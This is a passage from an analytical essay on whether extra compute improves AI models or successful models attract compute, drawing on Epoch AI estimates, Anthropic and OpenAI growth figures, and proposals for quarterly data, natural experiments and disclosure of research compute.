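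The evidence is clearer that good models attract compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic soon signed larger deals with its cloud suppliers and rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which moved those chips from a developer with a weaker model to one with a stronger model and more customers. Similarly, OpenAI had only about 0.1 million H100e at the end of 2023, when GPT-4 was still the best model, and 17 times as much two years later.

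This process would produce a correlation between compute and model quality even if extra chips did nothing to improve the models. But extra chips probably do improve them, so that a good model brings in revenue, the revenue pays for chips, and the chips help build the next model. Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in the year before its success in early 2026.

Delays make it harder to separate the two effects. Researchers need months to turn new chips into experiments, a trained model and a public release. A company's 2026 models may therefore reflect its late-2025 fleet more than its current one, but the length of the delay is unknown and could differ between companies. A company can also choose to wait. Anthropic said in November that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

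### What evidence would settle the question?

Quarterly estimates of each developer's compute would help show whether compute or success came first. If compute is the main cause, a developer that adds chips faster than its competitors should start to gain on them in model scores some months later. If success is the main cause, the scores should rise first. Epoch AI's current comparison of the five developers has only year-end figures, which are too few and too uncertain for this test.

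Stronger evidence would come from cases where a company's compute changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of its models. Examples include the heating problems in early GB200 racks, the cooling work that reduced Colossus 1's capacity in late 2025, and the export controls that have limited Chinese developers' access to chips. Researchers could check whether the developers involved later fell behind similar ones that were not affected.

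Researchers would also need to know what the chips were used for. Total compute includes chips that serve customers, and a company may add more of these because its model is popular. Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how much compute they use for each purpose and have independent auditors check the figures. Researchers could then compare model quality with research compute alone.

Anthropic and OpenAI could publish the training compute behind the loss figures they have already released. Others could then measure how much each model improved beyond what its extra compute would predict. Davidson asks companies for related data on how their algorithmic improvements perform at different scales.

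A company could test this most directly by reducing compute for randomly chosen research projects and comparing their progress with the rest. Google came close to this when it paused some research projects in 2024. But it presumably paused the ones it considered least urgent, so any effect on its models would understate the value of the compute it kept for the others.
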